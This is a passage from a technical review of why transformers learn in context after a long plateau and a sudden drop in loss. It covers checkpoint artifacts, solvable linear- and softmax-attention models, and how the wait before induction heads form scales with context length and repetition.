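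In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for breakthroughs that the average loss hides. Their method, POLCA, splits each change in loss by individual example and by the direction in which the weights moved, then groups examples whose losses changed together along the same direction. They tested it on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. The model's average loss leveled off after about 1,000 updates. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the skill of carrying a one. In the best of these groups, only 51% of the examples involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best POLCA group.

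About 36% of the POLCA groups had a "hidden breakthrough" after the average had leveled off, and none of the groups from ordinary loss curves did. However, Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where improvement accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. The count shows that some learning happened late, but its sharpness has to be judged from the curves. The method also needs frequent checkpoints (every 20 updates in the addition experiment), and they have tried it only on small models.

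### Steps that sparse checkpoints create

Wide gaps between checkpoints can make a gradual rise look like a step. The full-scale models of Olsson and colleagues have checkpoints at about 1.07, 2.15 and 4.29 billion tokens. The sigmoid above would have values of 0.01, 0.13 and 0.94 at those checkpoints, so most of the rise would fall between the second and third, where a straight climb would look the same as an instant jump.

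Sparse checkpoints can also make separate events seem simultaneous. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) found that BERT, an earlier kind of language model, seemed to improve at using short and long stretches of context at the same time, while a modified version improved at one and then the other. The paper notes that the ordinary model changed later in training, when checkpoints were further apart, which may explain the apparent coincidence. Olsson and colleagues similarly note that they have only 15 checkpoints for their large models, so it is less surprising that induction heads and the better in-context learning score appear together.

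### What counts as abrupt

The in-context learning score of the small models is the best evidence for an abrupt change. It involves no threshold, and checkpoints are 50 million tokens apart, so about 40 fall within the window of 1 to 3 billion tokens. The bump in the total loss also supports an abrupt change, because the total loss is an average, and averaging tends to smooth out jumps that happen at different times. Prefix matching, logit attribution and mean rank are consistent with an abrupt change in the run that Aoyama and colleagues examined. Accuracy on its own would be weak evidence, and the full-scale models show only that most of the change happened within one or two doublings of the token count.

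Even so, "abrupt" here means that in-context learning improved much faster than it did before or after, not that it improved almost instantly. Olsson and colleagues place the change between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens across their models, so it took about as long as the training that preceded it. A solvable model whose loss stays flat for a long time and then drops in a small fraction of that time would predict a sharper change than these runs show.

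## Why do solvable attention models show a long wait and then a sudden drop?

When a model's output depends on a product of weights and all of them start small, each weight learns slowly until the others have grown. The function $L(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-ab)^2$, introduced earlier as an example of a saddle point, already behaves this way. Under gradient flow its two weights obey

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(1-ab).$$

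If both weights start at 0.01, each grows at a rate of only about 0.01, even though their product is 0.0001 and its target is 1. As the weights grow, they speed each other up until the product nears 1 and the growth stops. A single weight with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$ has no such delay, because its rate of change is $1-a$, which is highest at the start. With three weights and a target of $abc = 1$, the delay is much longer, because each weight's growth rate depends on the product of the other two, which are both small at the start.

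The table gives the time until the product reaches half its target.

| Starting size of each weight | One weight | Two weights | Three weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 4.6 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 0.7 | 6.9 | 999 |

Dividing the weights' starting size by ten adds 2.3 units of time to the wait when there are two weights, and makes the wait about ten times as long when there are three. Both patterns also occur in attention models.

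### Linear regression in the prompt

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, solved the training dynamics of linear attention on in-context linear regression. Each sequence contains $N$ example pairs $(x_n, y_n)$ and a query $x_q$. The inputs are vectors of $D$ numbers, and a hidden vector $w$ determines the labels through $y_n = w^\top x_n$. The model has to predict the query's label, $w^\top x_q$. With $D = 1$, a prompt might contain the pairs (2, 6) and (−1, −3) and the query 4, so $w$ is 3 and the answer is 12. Each sequence has a new random $w$, drawn from a distribution with mean zero, so memorizing any particular $w$ doesn't help.

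The model is a single layer of linear attention, which uses the attention scores directly instead of passing them through a softmax. Some blocks of the weight matrices start at zero and provably stay there. Without them, the prediction of one head is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} v\,y_n\,(x_n^\top U x_q) = v\,\beta^\top U x_q, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} y_n x_n.$$

The matrix $U$ combines the key and query weights and determines how strongly the query matches each example. The value weight $v$ scales the labels that the head adds up. In the small prompt above, $\beta$ is $(12+3)/2 = 7.5$, so the head outputs 12 if $vU = 0.4$, the inverse of the mean squared input, 2.5. This mean varies slightly between prompts while the weights stay fixed, so even a fully trained model makes some error when $N$ is finite.

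### One matrix for keys and queries

Many theoretical papers merge the key and query weights into a single trainable matrix $U$. The prediction of a head is then a sum of terms $v\,U_{jk}\,\beta_j x_{q,k}$, where $j$ and $k$ run over the $D$ input dimensions. The products $\beta_j x_{q,k}$ depend only on the prompt, and are called cubic features because each multiplies a label, an example input and a query input. The attention layer is exactly a two-layer linear network that takes these $D^2$ features as input, with the matrices $U$ as its first layer and the value weights $v$ as its second. Results about linear networks therefore carry over to this form of attention.

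The gradient vanishes in only two situations, when all the weights are zero and when the loss is at its minimum. Training from small weights therefore has one plateau and one drop. If the inputs vary equally in all directions and the weights start at a very small scale $\varepsilon$ (the overall size of each layer), the squared size $s$ of the value weights follows

$$\tau\,\frac{ds}{dt} = 2s\left(\sqrt{D} - \kappa s\right), \qquad \kappa = 1 + \frac{1+D}{N}.$$

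The time constant $\tau$ depends on the learning rate. This is the equation of logistic growth, which the product of two weights in the opening example also obeys. Its solution gives the prediction at time $t$ as $g(t)\,\beta^\top x_q$, with

$$g(t) = \frac{e^{2\sqrt{D}\,t/\tau}}{\kappa\left(e^{2\sqrt{D}\,t/\tau} - 1\right) + \sqrt{D}/\varepsilon^2}.$$

The function $g$ is a sigmoid that rises from almost zero to $1/\kappa$. With $D = 4$ and $N = 31$, the formula gives these times, in units of $\tau$:

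| Initial scale $\varepsilon$ | $g$ half-way | $g$ from 10% to 90% | Loss half-way | Loss from 10% to 90% of its fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 0.9 |

The loss falls from 4 to about 0.56. A smaller starting scale $\varepsilon$ delays the drop but doesn't change how long it lasts, so the curve looks more abrupt. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the drop lasts about half as long as the wait before it. To make it last only a tenth as long, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about $3 \times 10^{-9}$. A value near 0.05 would make the wait and the drop equally long, roughly the proportion that Olsson and colleagues saw in language models. That match is weak evidence for the theory, because $\varepsilon$ can be chosen to fit.

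When the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, there is no complete formula for the curve. But the equations are simple while the weights are still small, and Zhang and colleagues derive the length of the plateau from them:

$$t_{\text{merged}} \approx \frac{\tau}{\lVert\Lambda^2\rVert}\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Its eigenvectors are directions in which the inputs vary independently, and each eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance in one of those directions. The norm $\lVert\Lambda^2\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the eigenvalues' fourth powers.

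Not every solvable attention model must produce a plateau. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) describes a single linear head whose weights approach their final values at rates set by the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If the remaining distance in each direction shrinks by a fixed fraction per unit of time, improvement is fastest at the start, as with the single weight above.

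### Separate keys and queries

Standard transformers train separate key and query matrices. In the simplest version, each has rank one, so $U = kq^\top$ for two vectors $k$ and $q$. Each head's prediction then has three trainable factors, $v$, $k$ and $q$, and the loss drops several times instead of once.

For inputs with $D$ distinct eigenvalues there are $2^D$ functions at which training could stall, one for each set of eigenvectors the model might have learned. From small initial weights, it passes through only $D+1$ of them. It learns the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue first and then the others in descending order. In each drop, the key and query vectors of one head grow and line up with the next eigenvector. After $m$ drops, the loss is

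$$L_m = \sum_{d=1}^{D}\lambda_d - \sum_{d=1}^{m} \lambda_d\left(1 + \frac{1 + \sum_j \lambda_j/\lambda_d}{N}\right)^{-1}.$$

Zhang and colleagues tested this with $D = 4$, $N = 31$, four heads and eigenvalues of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The formula predicts these losses:

| Eigenvectors learned | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

In six simulated runs with different initial weights, the plateaus were at the predicted heights. On the intermediate plateaus, the model can already learn in context to some extent. It performs regression using only the directions it has learned so far, a method known as principal component regression, and each drop adds a direction.

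The length of a plateau follows from the growth of a single head. Once $k$ and $q$ point along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, and both have the same size as $v$, the equations reduce to

$$\tau\,\frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda^2 v^2 - \lambda^3\left(1 + \frac{1 + \sum_j \lambda_j/\lambda}{N}\right)v^5.$$

While $v$ is small, the last term is negligible and the growth rate is $\lambda^2 v^2$. Dividing by $v^2$ and integrating gives

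$$\frac{1}{v(0)} - \frac{1}{v(t)} = \frac{\lambda^2 t}{\tau}.$$

By the end of the plateau, $v(t)$ is much larger than $v(0)$, so the second term on the left hardly matters:

$$t_{\text{separate}} \approx \frac{\tau}{\lambda^2\,v(0)}$$

With merged weights, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the weights, so every tenfold increase takes the same time. With separate weights, it is proportional to the square of their size, so growing from 0.001 to 0.01 takes ten times as long as growing from 0.01 to 0.1. The table applies both formulas to the eigenvalues above, with results in units of $\tau$. For the separate weights, it shows only the first plateau, where $\lambda = 0.4$. The two formulas define the starting size slightly differently, so the trend down each column matters more than any single comparison.

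| Starting size | Merged | Separate, first plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24 | 625 |
| 0.001 | 37 | 6,250 |
| 0.0001 | 49 | 62,500 |

Separate weights also make the first drop much sharper. By the equation for $v$, most of the drop takes about 10 time constants, which is less than 2% of the wait if the starting size is 0.01. So although the version with separate weights has a more realistic architecture, it fits the curves of Olsson and colleagues worse unless its initial weights are much larger.

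For later plateaus, $v(0)$ is the size of the next head when that plateau begins. The head may already have grown a little, and how much depends on its random initial weights, so the timing of later drops varies more between seeds.

### Why one head grows at a time

Growth proportional to the square of a weight also explains why the heads grow one at a time. Suppose two heads are aligned with the same eigenvector, and their value weights start at 0.01 and 0.009. By the formula above, the first leaves the plateau after about $100\,\tau/\lambda^2$, when the second has reached only about 0.09. The first head soon accounts for that eigenvector, so the second stops growing along it. If growth were proportional to the weight itself, the second head would stay at 90% of the first one's size, and the two would grow together.

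*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) uses this difference to separate two causes of plateaus. In two-layer linear networks, directions with stronger correlations in the data grow faster, so the data produce the stages. In linear attention with separate keys and queries, small differences between the heads' initial weights can produce stages by themselves. The 2025 simulations support this. With eigenvalues of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, the loss paused between two directions of equal variance for some seeds but not others.

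The 2026 paper also shows that the best solution of a narrow network is a point of zero gradient in any wider network of the same kind. Training an attention layer with many heads can therefore stall at the best performance possible with one head, then with two, and so on. This mechanism doesn't depend on linear regression, though the full analysis of training covers only simple architectures.

### How general are the two laws?

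The logarithm and the power law also appear in ordinary fully connected networks. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, derived the first plateau's length for such networks with smooth activation functions. This length depends on the number of layers that start at the small scale $\varepsilon$, not on the total depth. With one such layer, the wait doesn't grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. With two it grows as $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, with three as $1/\varepsilon$ and with four as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Merged attention has two small factors and separate attention has three, so both fit the pattern. However, the theorem doesn't cover attention, and it requires the target to have some linear correlation with the input.

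Under the logarithmic law, the loss can also fall in several steps. In *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, Mainali and Teixeira (2025) exactly solved a linear head with two trainable matrices and vector labels, assuming that all tasks share the eigenvectors of the inputs. Each eigenvector has its own pair of weights and follows its own sigmoid, with a wait proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\lambda^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the starting value of the pair's product. An eigenvector with half the variance takes about four times as long, so the loss falls in steps. In the merged model of Zhang and colleagues, all directions share one value weight per head and leave the plateau together.

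### Heads of higher rank

Real heads have key and query matrices of rank higher than one. A head of rank $R$ has $R$ pairs of key and query vectors but only one value weight, in the model that Zhang and colleagues analyze. They trained such models on inputs with eight dimensions and counted the plateaus:

| Rank $R$ | Conspicuous plateaus | Eigenvectors learned at each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
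| 2 | 4 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 0, 4 |

A long plateau occurs only when learning another direction requires a new head. Once a head's value weight has grown, it speeds up the growth of every key and query pair in that head. The next pair then starts with only two small factors, which grow exponentially. A model with rank-$R$ heads can therefore learn up to $R$ directions in quick succession, with brief pauses or none, before the next long plateau. In this example, increasing the rank from one to eight would leave only the initial plateau. The number of visible steps depends on both the data and how the designer divides the weights among heads.

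### Larger initial weights and softmax attention

All of these results assume small initial weights. In simulations, larger initial weights shortened the plateaus of both versions. Zhang and colleagues varied the initial scale from $10^{-6}$ to 0.1 with merged weights, but only from 0.02 to 0.8 with separate ones. At the largest scale, the plateaus disappeared and the loss decayed exponentially from the start. Theorists call this the lazy regime, and they call training from small initial weights the rich regime.

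Intermediate scales gave curves that combined early decay with a later, gentler drop. Zhang and colleagues say this mixture is common in practice, citing the emergence of induction heads in language models as an example. Their remark is about how the curves look and is not backed by a fit to data, but it does mean that their closed-form sigmoid may describe a limit that language models don't reach.

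The same pattern appeared with the softmax restored. The loss dropped once with merged keys and queries and several times with separate rank-one weights, although training slowed between drops instead of almost stopping. The paper gives no formula for these softmax runs. Linear attention also gave similar but noisier curves with 32- and 64-dimensional inputs, and when the loss covered every example in the sequence instead of just the query.

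The task matters more. When Zhang and colleagues used the same fixed $w$ in 20% or more of the sequences, the merged model could lower its loss by memorizing that $w$, a form of in-weight learning. The weight blocks that had stayed at zero then became nonzero, so the simple equations no longer applied. Language models always have the option of lowering their loss by memorizing.

Whether heads learn one at a time also depends on the optimizer. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that a simplified form of Muon, which evens out the size of an update across directions, removes this pattern in linear attention. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, also differs from gradient flow.

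### Attention that has to wait for the embeddings

*Focus and Dilution* analyzes a model that is closer to a language model in some respects. It has softmax attention and trainable embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens), and it learns to predict the next token in sequences where that token depends only on the current one. One token is much more common than the others. From small initial weights, training goes through four stages:

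1. The embeddings and output weights grow along a single direction determined by the token frequencies. The attention weights barely change, because their gradient vanishes when everything is near zero.
2. The model reaches a second saddle point, where it predicts each token at its overall frequency. The attention weights now grow exponentially, and attention concentrates on the most common token.
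3. The embeddings of the common and rare tokens move apart. Rare tokens then pay less attention to the common one.
4. Small differences in frequency among the rare tokens open a new direction for the embeddings, and the cycle can begin again.

The first two stages each take a time proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, as one would again expect from two small factors. These are the embeddings and output weights in the first stage, and the keys and queries in the second. In this model, attention starts learning late because it has nothing useful to act on until the embeddings have formed. The total loss can already fall during this wait as the model learns token frequencies.

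In an experiment with four tokens, attention to the most common one increased between about steps 350 and 550, after which the other tokens attended to it less. Attention also focused on common tokens and then spread out again when the model trained on WikiText and TinyStories, two collections of English text. But the analysis covers a single attention layer, and predicting the artificial sequences requires no in-context learning. The results support the idea that attention can escape from successive saddle points, but not a claim about when induction heads form.

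*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) studies successive saddle points in softmax attention with several heads, on a task where some earlier positions matter more than others. It argues that capturing the stages requires tracking the value and attention weights together. Some theories simplify the mathematics by freezing one group of weights while another trains, which can hide the interaction that produces the wait.

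### From time constants to updates and tokens

The solvable models predict that the loss will stay flat and then fall, either along a sigmoid or in a series of steps. They also predict that a model will learn input directions with more variance first, and that the flat period will lengthen logarithmically or as a power law as the initial weights get smaller. They don't predict the order in which the parts of an induction circuit form, because a single layer of linear attention contains neither a previous-token head nor an induction head that reads its output.

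None of the formulas gives the wait in tokens. If one time constant lasts 1,000 updates, then with $D = 4$, $N = 31$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the merged model's loss is halfway down after about 2,200 updates. That is about 35,000 sequences with a batch size of $B = 16$ and 1.1 million with $B = 512$. The number of updates is the same for both because the population loss has no batch size, whereas the language models of Aoyama and colleagues needed fewer updates with larger batches. The formulas do include the context length, through $N$, so they can predict how changing it should affect the wait.

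## What do the solvable models say about how long the wait lasts?

For linear regression in the prompt, the formulas predict that context length hardly affects the wait. Neither plateau formula for linear attention contains $N$, because every example pair carries some information about the hidden vector $w$, and a head can start by averaging them all. But an induction head must attend to one particular token. Softmax attention starts out nearly uniform, so in a context of $S$ tokens the relevant one gets only about $1/S$ of the weight and contributes little to the prediction or the gradient. Models in which attention must find one relevant token predict that the wait depends on context length, though the strength of this effect varies between models.

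### Three parameters and a cliff

Reddy (2023) simplified the labeling task of Chan and colleagues in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*. Each sequence contains $N$ items, each followed by its label, and then a target item to label. The items belong to classes, each class has one of $M$ possible labels, and at least one item in the context shares the target's class. A network can solve the task by in-weight learning or by copying the label of a matching item. Reddy mostly used $N = 8$ and $M = 32$.

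The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier. Its in-context accuracy rose slowly and then jumped to nearly 100%. During the slow rise, the network learned to guess among the labels in the context, which raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8 without searching for a matching example. Previous-token attention and matching both appeared when accuracy jumped.

Reddy reproduced this curve with a model that has only three parameters, one per layer:

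- $\theta_1$ sets how strongly each label attends to the item just before it, which is the job of a previous-token head.
- $\theta_2$ sets how strongly the target attends to a label whose preceding item matches it, which is the job of an induction head.
- $\theta_3$ sets how strongly the classifier favors the label it receives.

The correct label's attention score $y$ and its attention weight $A$ are

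$$y = \theta_2\,\frac{e^{\theta_1}}{e^{\theta_1}+N}, \qquad A = \frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N},$$

and the loss is

$$L = \ln\!\left(1 + (N-1)\,e^{-z} + (M-N)\,e^{-z'}\right), \qquad z = \theta_3\,\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}, \qquad z' = \theta_3 A.$$

Here $z$ is the correct label's logit minus the logit of each wrong label in the context, and $z'$ is the correct label's logit minus the logit of each label not in the context.

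All three parameters start at zero. Since $\theta_3$ multiplies both leads, changing $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$ has no effect on the loss at first. Only $\theta_3$ has a nonzero gradient, of size $(M-N)/(M(2N+1))$, or about 0.044 in Reddy's setting. As $\theta_3$ grows, the loss falls from $\ln 32 \approx 3.47$ toward $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$, the loss from guessing at random among the labels in the context. Once $\theta_3$ is positive, the gradient for $\theta_2$ becomes nonzero, and once $\theta_2$ is also positive, so does the gradient for $\theta_1$.

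The loss then falls abruptly, at what Reddy calls a cliff. Because one softmax is nested inside another, a modest change in the first layer can make a nearly useless circuit work. With $\theta_2 = 6$, for example, raising $\theta_1$ from 0 to 2 to 4 raises the attention on the correct label from 0.11 to 0.53 to 0.92.

This account implies that the network needs the slow phase to reach the cliff. Reddy tested that by setting $M = N$, so that every possible label appeared in every context and guessing among them did not help. The starting slope is then zero, and the origin becomes a saddle point. The network learned the in-context solution with only two of six seeds and settled into a worse one with the other four. But language models may not need this particular slow phase. As Reddy points out, many use the same vectors to read and to predict tokens, which could provide $\theta_3$ from the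 start.

Burstiness, $r$, is the number of times items of one class occur in a context. Raising it favored in-context learning over in-weight learning in Reddy's experiments, as in those of Chan and colleagues. Reddy suggests that the two abilities race to reduce the same loss, and that repeats speed up in-context learning by providing more examples to copy from. However, the analysis of the cliff assumes $r = 1$ and gives no formula for the wait. It does hint that context length matters, since doubling $N$ to 16 cuts the starting slope to about a third.

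### A wait that grows with the square of the context

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived the same three parameters from a model that starts with many more. Their task also has $N$ item–label pairs and a query, but every item and label is a newly drawn random vector, so there is nothing to memorize. The model has two attention layers and a linear output layer. It merges the key and query matrices, has no value matrices, and appends each layer's output to the existing vector instead of adding it, which keeps different kinds of information separate. That leaves $28D^2$ weights, or 28,672 for $D = 32$.

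Muşat and colleagues proved that training moves these weights through only 19 dimensions, whatever the values of $D$ and $N$. The proof relies on symmetry. Rotating all the items and labels in the same way doesn't change the data distribution, so it can't change the average gradient either. Only multiples of the identity matrix stay the same under every rotation, so each block of the gradient that links items and labels reduces to a single number. By a similar argument, each block that links positions reduces to two numbers, one for "same position" and one for "the other half of this pair", and the blocks that mix the two kinds of information are zero. Weights that start at zero already have this form, and every gradient step preserves it.

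In simulations, only three of the 19 numbers grew large, and they correspond to $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$. When Muşat and colleagues trained these three alone, the loss curve looked much the same, except that the drop came slightly earlier. The other 16 therefore don't seem to help the circuit form.

Their theorem about timing makes several assumptions:

- All weights start at zero.
- Training follows gradient flow on the population loss.
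- The items, labels and position vectors all have length one and are at right angles to each other, which requires $D \ge 2N$.
- Only the three parameters can change.
- The query always matches the last pair, and no position attends to itself.

A parameter counts as having emerged here once it exceeds 1/2. Under these conditions, the output weight $\theta_3$ emerges first, after a time of order $N$. Matching ($\theta_2$) emerges next and previous-token attention ($\theta_1$) last, both after a time of order $N^2$. Whether real models follow this order is a separate question from how long they take.

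The rates are easiest to see for large $N$, where the equations simplify. Until attention becomes concentrated,

$$\frac{d\theta_3}{dt} \approx \frac{1-\theta_3}{N}, \qquad \frac{d\theta_2}{dt} \approx \frac{\theta_3\,e^{\theta_1}}{2N^2}, \qquad \frac{d\theta_1}{dt} \approx \theta_2\,\frac{d\theta_2}{dt}.$$

Untrained attention returns the average of everything in the context. The correct label makes up about $1/(2N)$ of that average, so returning the average is still better than predicting nothing, and the output weight therefore grows at a rate of order $1/N$.

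Matching has only a weak effect on the loss at first, for two reasons. The correct label can match the query only through what the first layer has copied to that label, and the right item makes up only about $1/(2N)$ of the copied content. Raising the correct label's score then changes the loss only by order $1/N$, because the label has a small share of the second layer's attention. The combined effect is of order $1/N^2$.

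Previous-token attention helps only once matching can use it, so its growth rate is $\theta_2$ times that of matching. It therefore grows more slowly than matching while $\theta_2$ is below 1, and faster after that. The factor $e^{\theta_1}$ speeds up both, so slow growth turns into a sudden, sharp rise.

For $N = 100$, $\theta_3$ emerges in these equations at about 70 units of time, $\theta_2$ at 9,700 and $\theta_1$ at 17,200. By the definition of Muşat and colleagues, in-context learning has emerged at that last point, but the attention weight on the correct label has risen only from 0.00500 to about 0.00504, and the loss has barely changed. The loss falls at about 25,000, or roughly $2.5N^2$. Defining emergence by the fall in loss would therefore make it about 45% later, but the time would still grow as $N^2$.

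Muşat and colleagues confirmed the quadratic growth in simulations, but these kept the theorem's main assumptions, including the restriction to three parameters. If the law held more generally, doubling $N$ would quadruple the number of updates and, with a fixed batch size, multiply the number of tokens by about eight, because each sequence would also be twice as long.

The reduction to a few dimensions does apply more widely. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, by Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), extends it to attention models with several layers and heads, and to a range of tasks, including multi-step lookups. They proved that a model that starts in the low-dimensional space stays there. They showed only in experiments that training moves other models toward that space, and a real model starts outside it, with random weights.

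### One relevant token

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, studied a simpler search that needs only one attention layer. The input is a sequence of $S$ random vectors with $D$ dimensions each, and the correct output is a fixed matrix $W^*$ times the last vector. The model has to learn both where to look and what to do with what it finds. It has one trainable attention score per position and a trainable matrix $W$:

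$$\hat{y} = W \sum_{t=1}^{S} \text{softmax}(a)_t\, x_t$$

Two quantities describe the whole of training. One is $w$, the extent to which $W$ has grown toward $W^*$. The other is $\Delta$, the attention score of the last position minus that of any other. With $\alpha$ as the attention weight on the last position, they obey

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \alpha g - (1-\alpha)h, \qquad \frac{d\Delta}{dt} = \alpha(1-\alpha)\,w\,(g+h),$$

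where

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{D}-\alpha w}{D}, \qquad h = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,w}{D(S-1)}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+(S-1)e^{-\Delta}}.$$

The term $g$ comes from the relevant token and $h$ from the irrelevant ones. At the start, $w$ and $\Delta$ are zero and $\alpha$ is $1/S$. Attention can't improve yet, because attending to the relevant token doesn't help until the model has learned to use it. Meanwhile, $w$ grows at a rate of only $1/(\sqrt{D}\,S)$. As it grows, attention starts to shift toward the relevant token, which makes $w$ grow faster.

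By approximating these equations near the start, Zucchet and colleagues estimated how long the loss takes to fall by a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its initial value:

$$T_\varepsilon \approx \frac{\sqrt{D}\,S}{2}\,\ln\!\left(\varepsilon\sqrt{D}\,S\right)$$

For $D = 64$, $S = 256$ and $\varepsilon = 0.8$, the wait is $1{,}024 \times \ln(1{,}638)$, or about 7,600 units of gradient-flow time. Doubling the sequence length to $S = 512$ makes it $2{,}048 \times \ln(3{,}277)$, or about 16,600 units, which is about 2.2 times as long.

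The formula gets the trend nearly right but not the length. Zucchet and colleagues also simulated the toy model and fitted a power law to the results, which gives only about 2,800 for $S = 256$. The approximation holds only while $w$ and $\Delta$ are small, well before the loss has fallen by 80%, and it leaves out most of the exponential growth that softmax produces. If one keeps the exponential, the early equations become

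$$\frac{dw}{dt} \approx \frac{e^{\Delta}}{\sqrt{D}\,S}, \qquad \frac{d\Delta}{dt} \approx \frac{w\,e^{\Delta}}{\sqrt{D}\,S}.$$

These have the same form as the equations of Muşat and colleagues for matching and previous-token attention, with $\sqrt{D}\,S$ in place of $2N^2$. The solution takes off after about $1.25\sqrt{D}\,S$, or 2,600 in this example, which is close to the simulations. This time contains no logarithm, so doubling $S$ doubles the wait. The two theories describe the same feedback loop, but in the induction circuit each round of feedback passes through two diluted attention layers instead of one.

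The reduction to two quantities assumes gradient flow, uniform initial attention, a matrix $W$ that starts at zero, and large $S$ and $D$. It seems fairly robust to relaxing these assumptions. When Zucchet and colleagues trained the toy model with random initial weights and ordinary batches of 32 sequences, the loss and attention curves stayed close to the predicted ones.

### Why repetition shortens the wait

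If the relevant token appears $r$ times in the context, uniform attention already gives it $r/S$ of the weight, so both $w$ and $\Delta$ receive larger gradients. In the formula, $S/r$ replaces $S$, so four copies in a context of 256 tokens should give the same wait as one copy in a context of 64. The toy simulations closely match this prediction. Muşat and colleagues likewise suggest that burstiness might act by shortening the effective context, though for their model this is only a hypothesis.

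Repetition across training sequences works differently. Zucchet and colleagues replaced the relevant token with the same special vector in a fraction $p$ of the sequences. The model sees that vector often, so it quickly learns the part of $W^*$ that applies to it. This is enough to make attention to the last position worthwhile, and better attention then helps the model learn the rest of $W^*$. The predicted wait is proportional to

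$$\frac{\sqrt{D}\,S}{\sqrt{p^2 D + (1-p)^2}}.$$

With $D = 64$, the wait is about 17% shorter at $p = 0.1$ and 75% shorter at $p = 0.5$. The toy model leaves the plateau sooner even on test data without repeats. This advantage is temporary because the model later learns the rarer directions more slowly than it would have without repetition.

### From the toy model to transformers

Zucchet and colleagues next trained standard transformers with two layers and four heads, using the Adam optimizer. They removed layer normalization, a step that rescales the vectors between layers, and put the relevant token at a random position with a marker on it, so the model had to find it by content. The loss still stayed flat and then dropped sharply.

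They also tested associative recall, which requires an induction circuit. In the sequence "Y I A X U R Z Y C A Z", for example, the letters form pairs and the answer to the final Z is Y. The pairings change with every sequence. $V$ is the number of different tokens, and the wait ends when accuracy reaches 5%. The table gives the fitted waits, in gradient-flow time for the toy model and in updates for the transformers.

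| Setting | Fitted wait | Effect of doubling $S$ or $N$ | Effect of doubling $D$ or $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model | $1.51\,S^{0.99}\,r^{-0.99}\,D^{0.49}$ | × 2.0 | × 1.4 |
| Transformer, one relevant token | $0.76\,D^{1.29}\,S^{0.80}\,r^{-0.80}$ | × 1.7 | × 2.4 |
| Transformer, associative recall | $0.55\,V^{0.79}\,N^{2.25}$ | × 4.8 | × 1.7 |

All three fits are close, with $R^2$ of at least 0.98. In the first two, the exponents of $S$ and $r$ are equal in size and opposite in sign because Zucchet and colleagues fitted a single exponent to the ratio $S/r$.

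The theory predicts the direction of every effect correctly, but its exponents are too inaccurate for forecasting. For a transformer with one relevant token, it would predict that quadrupling $D$ doubles the wait, whereas the fit implies a sixfold increase. Small changes to the task also alter the exponents. In a separate set of experiments, keeping the relevant token at the same position throughout training reduced the exponent of $S$ from 0.58 to 0.29, presumably because the model could then learn the token's position instead of how to recognize its content. Network size mattered less. Doubling the number of heads lengthened the wait by about 12% and doubling the number of layers by about 4%, although Zucchet and colleagues did not tune the learning rate for each size.

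The exponent of 2.25 for associative recall is close to the 2 that Muşat and colleagues derived. Zucchet and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the model has to learn two sparse attention patterns together and each adds to the exponent. In their runs, both patterns appeared in a single transition. But the agreement may be partly luck, because they chose the learning rate separately for each setting, and larger vocabularies and more pairs required smaller rates. A smaller learning rate usually requires more updates for the same progress, so some of the growth with $N$ may come from the step size and not from the search.

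Repetition also helped with associative recall. Repeating the query's pair within the context shortened the wait by up to a factor of four, and making two tokens more common as queries across sequences shortened it by up to a factor of two. Both figures come from tests on data without repetition. Too much repetition led the models to overfit, because it allows shortcuts that fail on other data. For instance, if the query appears several times in the context, a model can often answer correctly by choosing the most frequent value, without looking for the query. With heavy repetition, accuracy on ordinary sequences began to improve only late in training, so a shorter wait on the training data doesn't guarantee that the general ability emerges sooner.

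### When a longer context costs less

How the wait grows with context length also depends on how often useful tokens occur. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) studies sequences from Markov chains with ten possible tokens, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. The table of probabilities varies between sequences, so the model has to infer it from the context. If the training data include enough different tables, a two-layer transformer first bases its predictions on how often each token has appeared in the sequence. It then switches abruptly to predicting from the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one, which requires an induction circuit.

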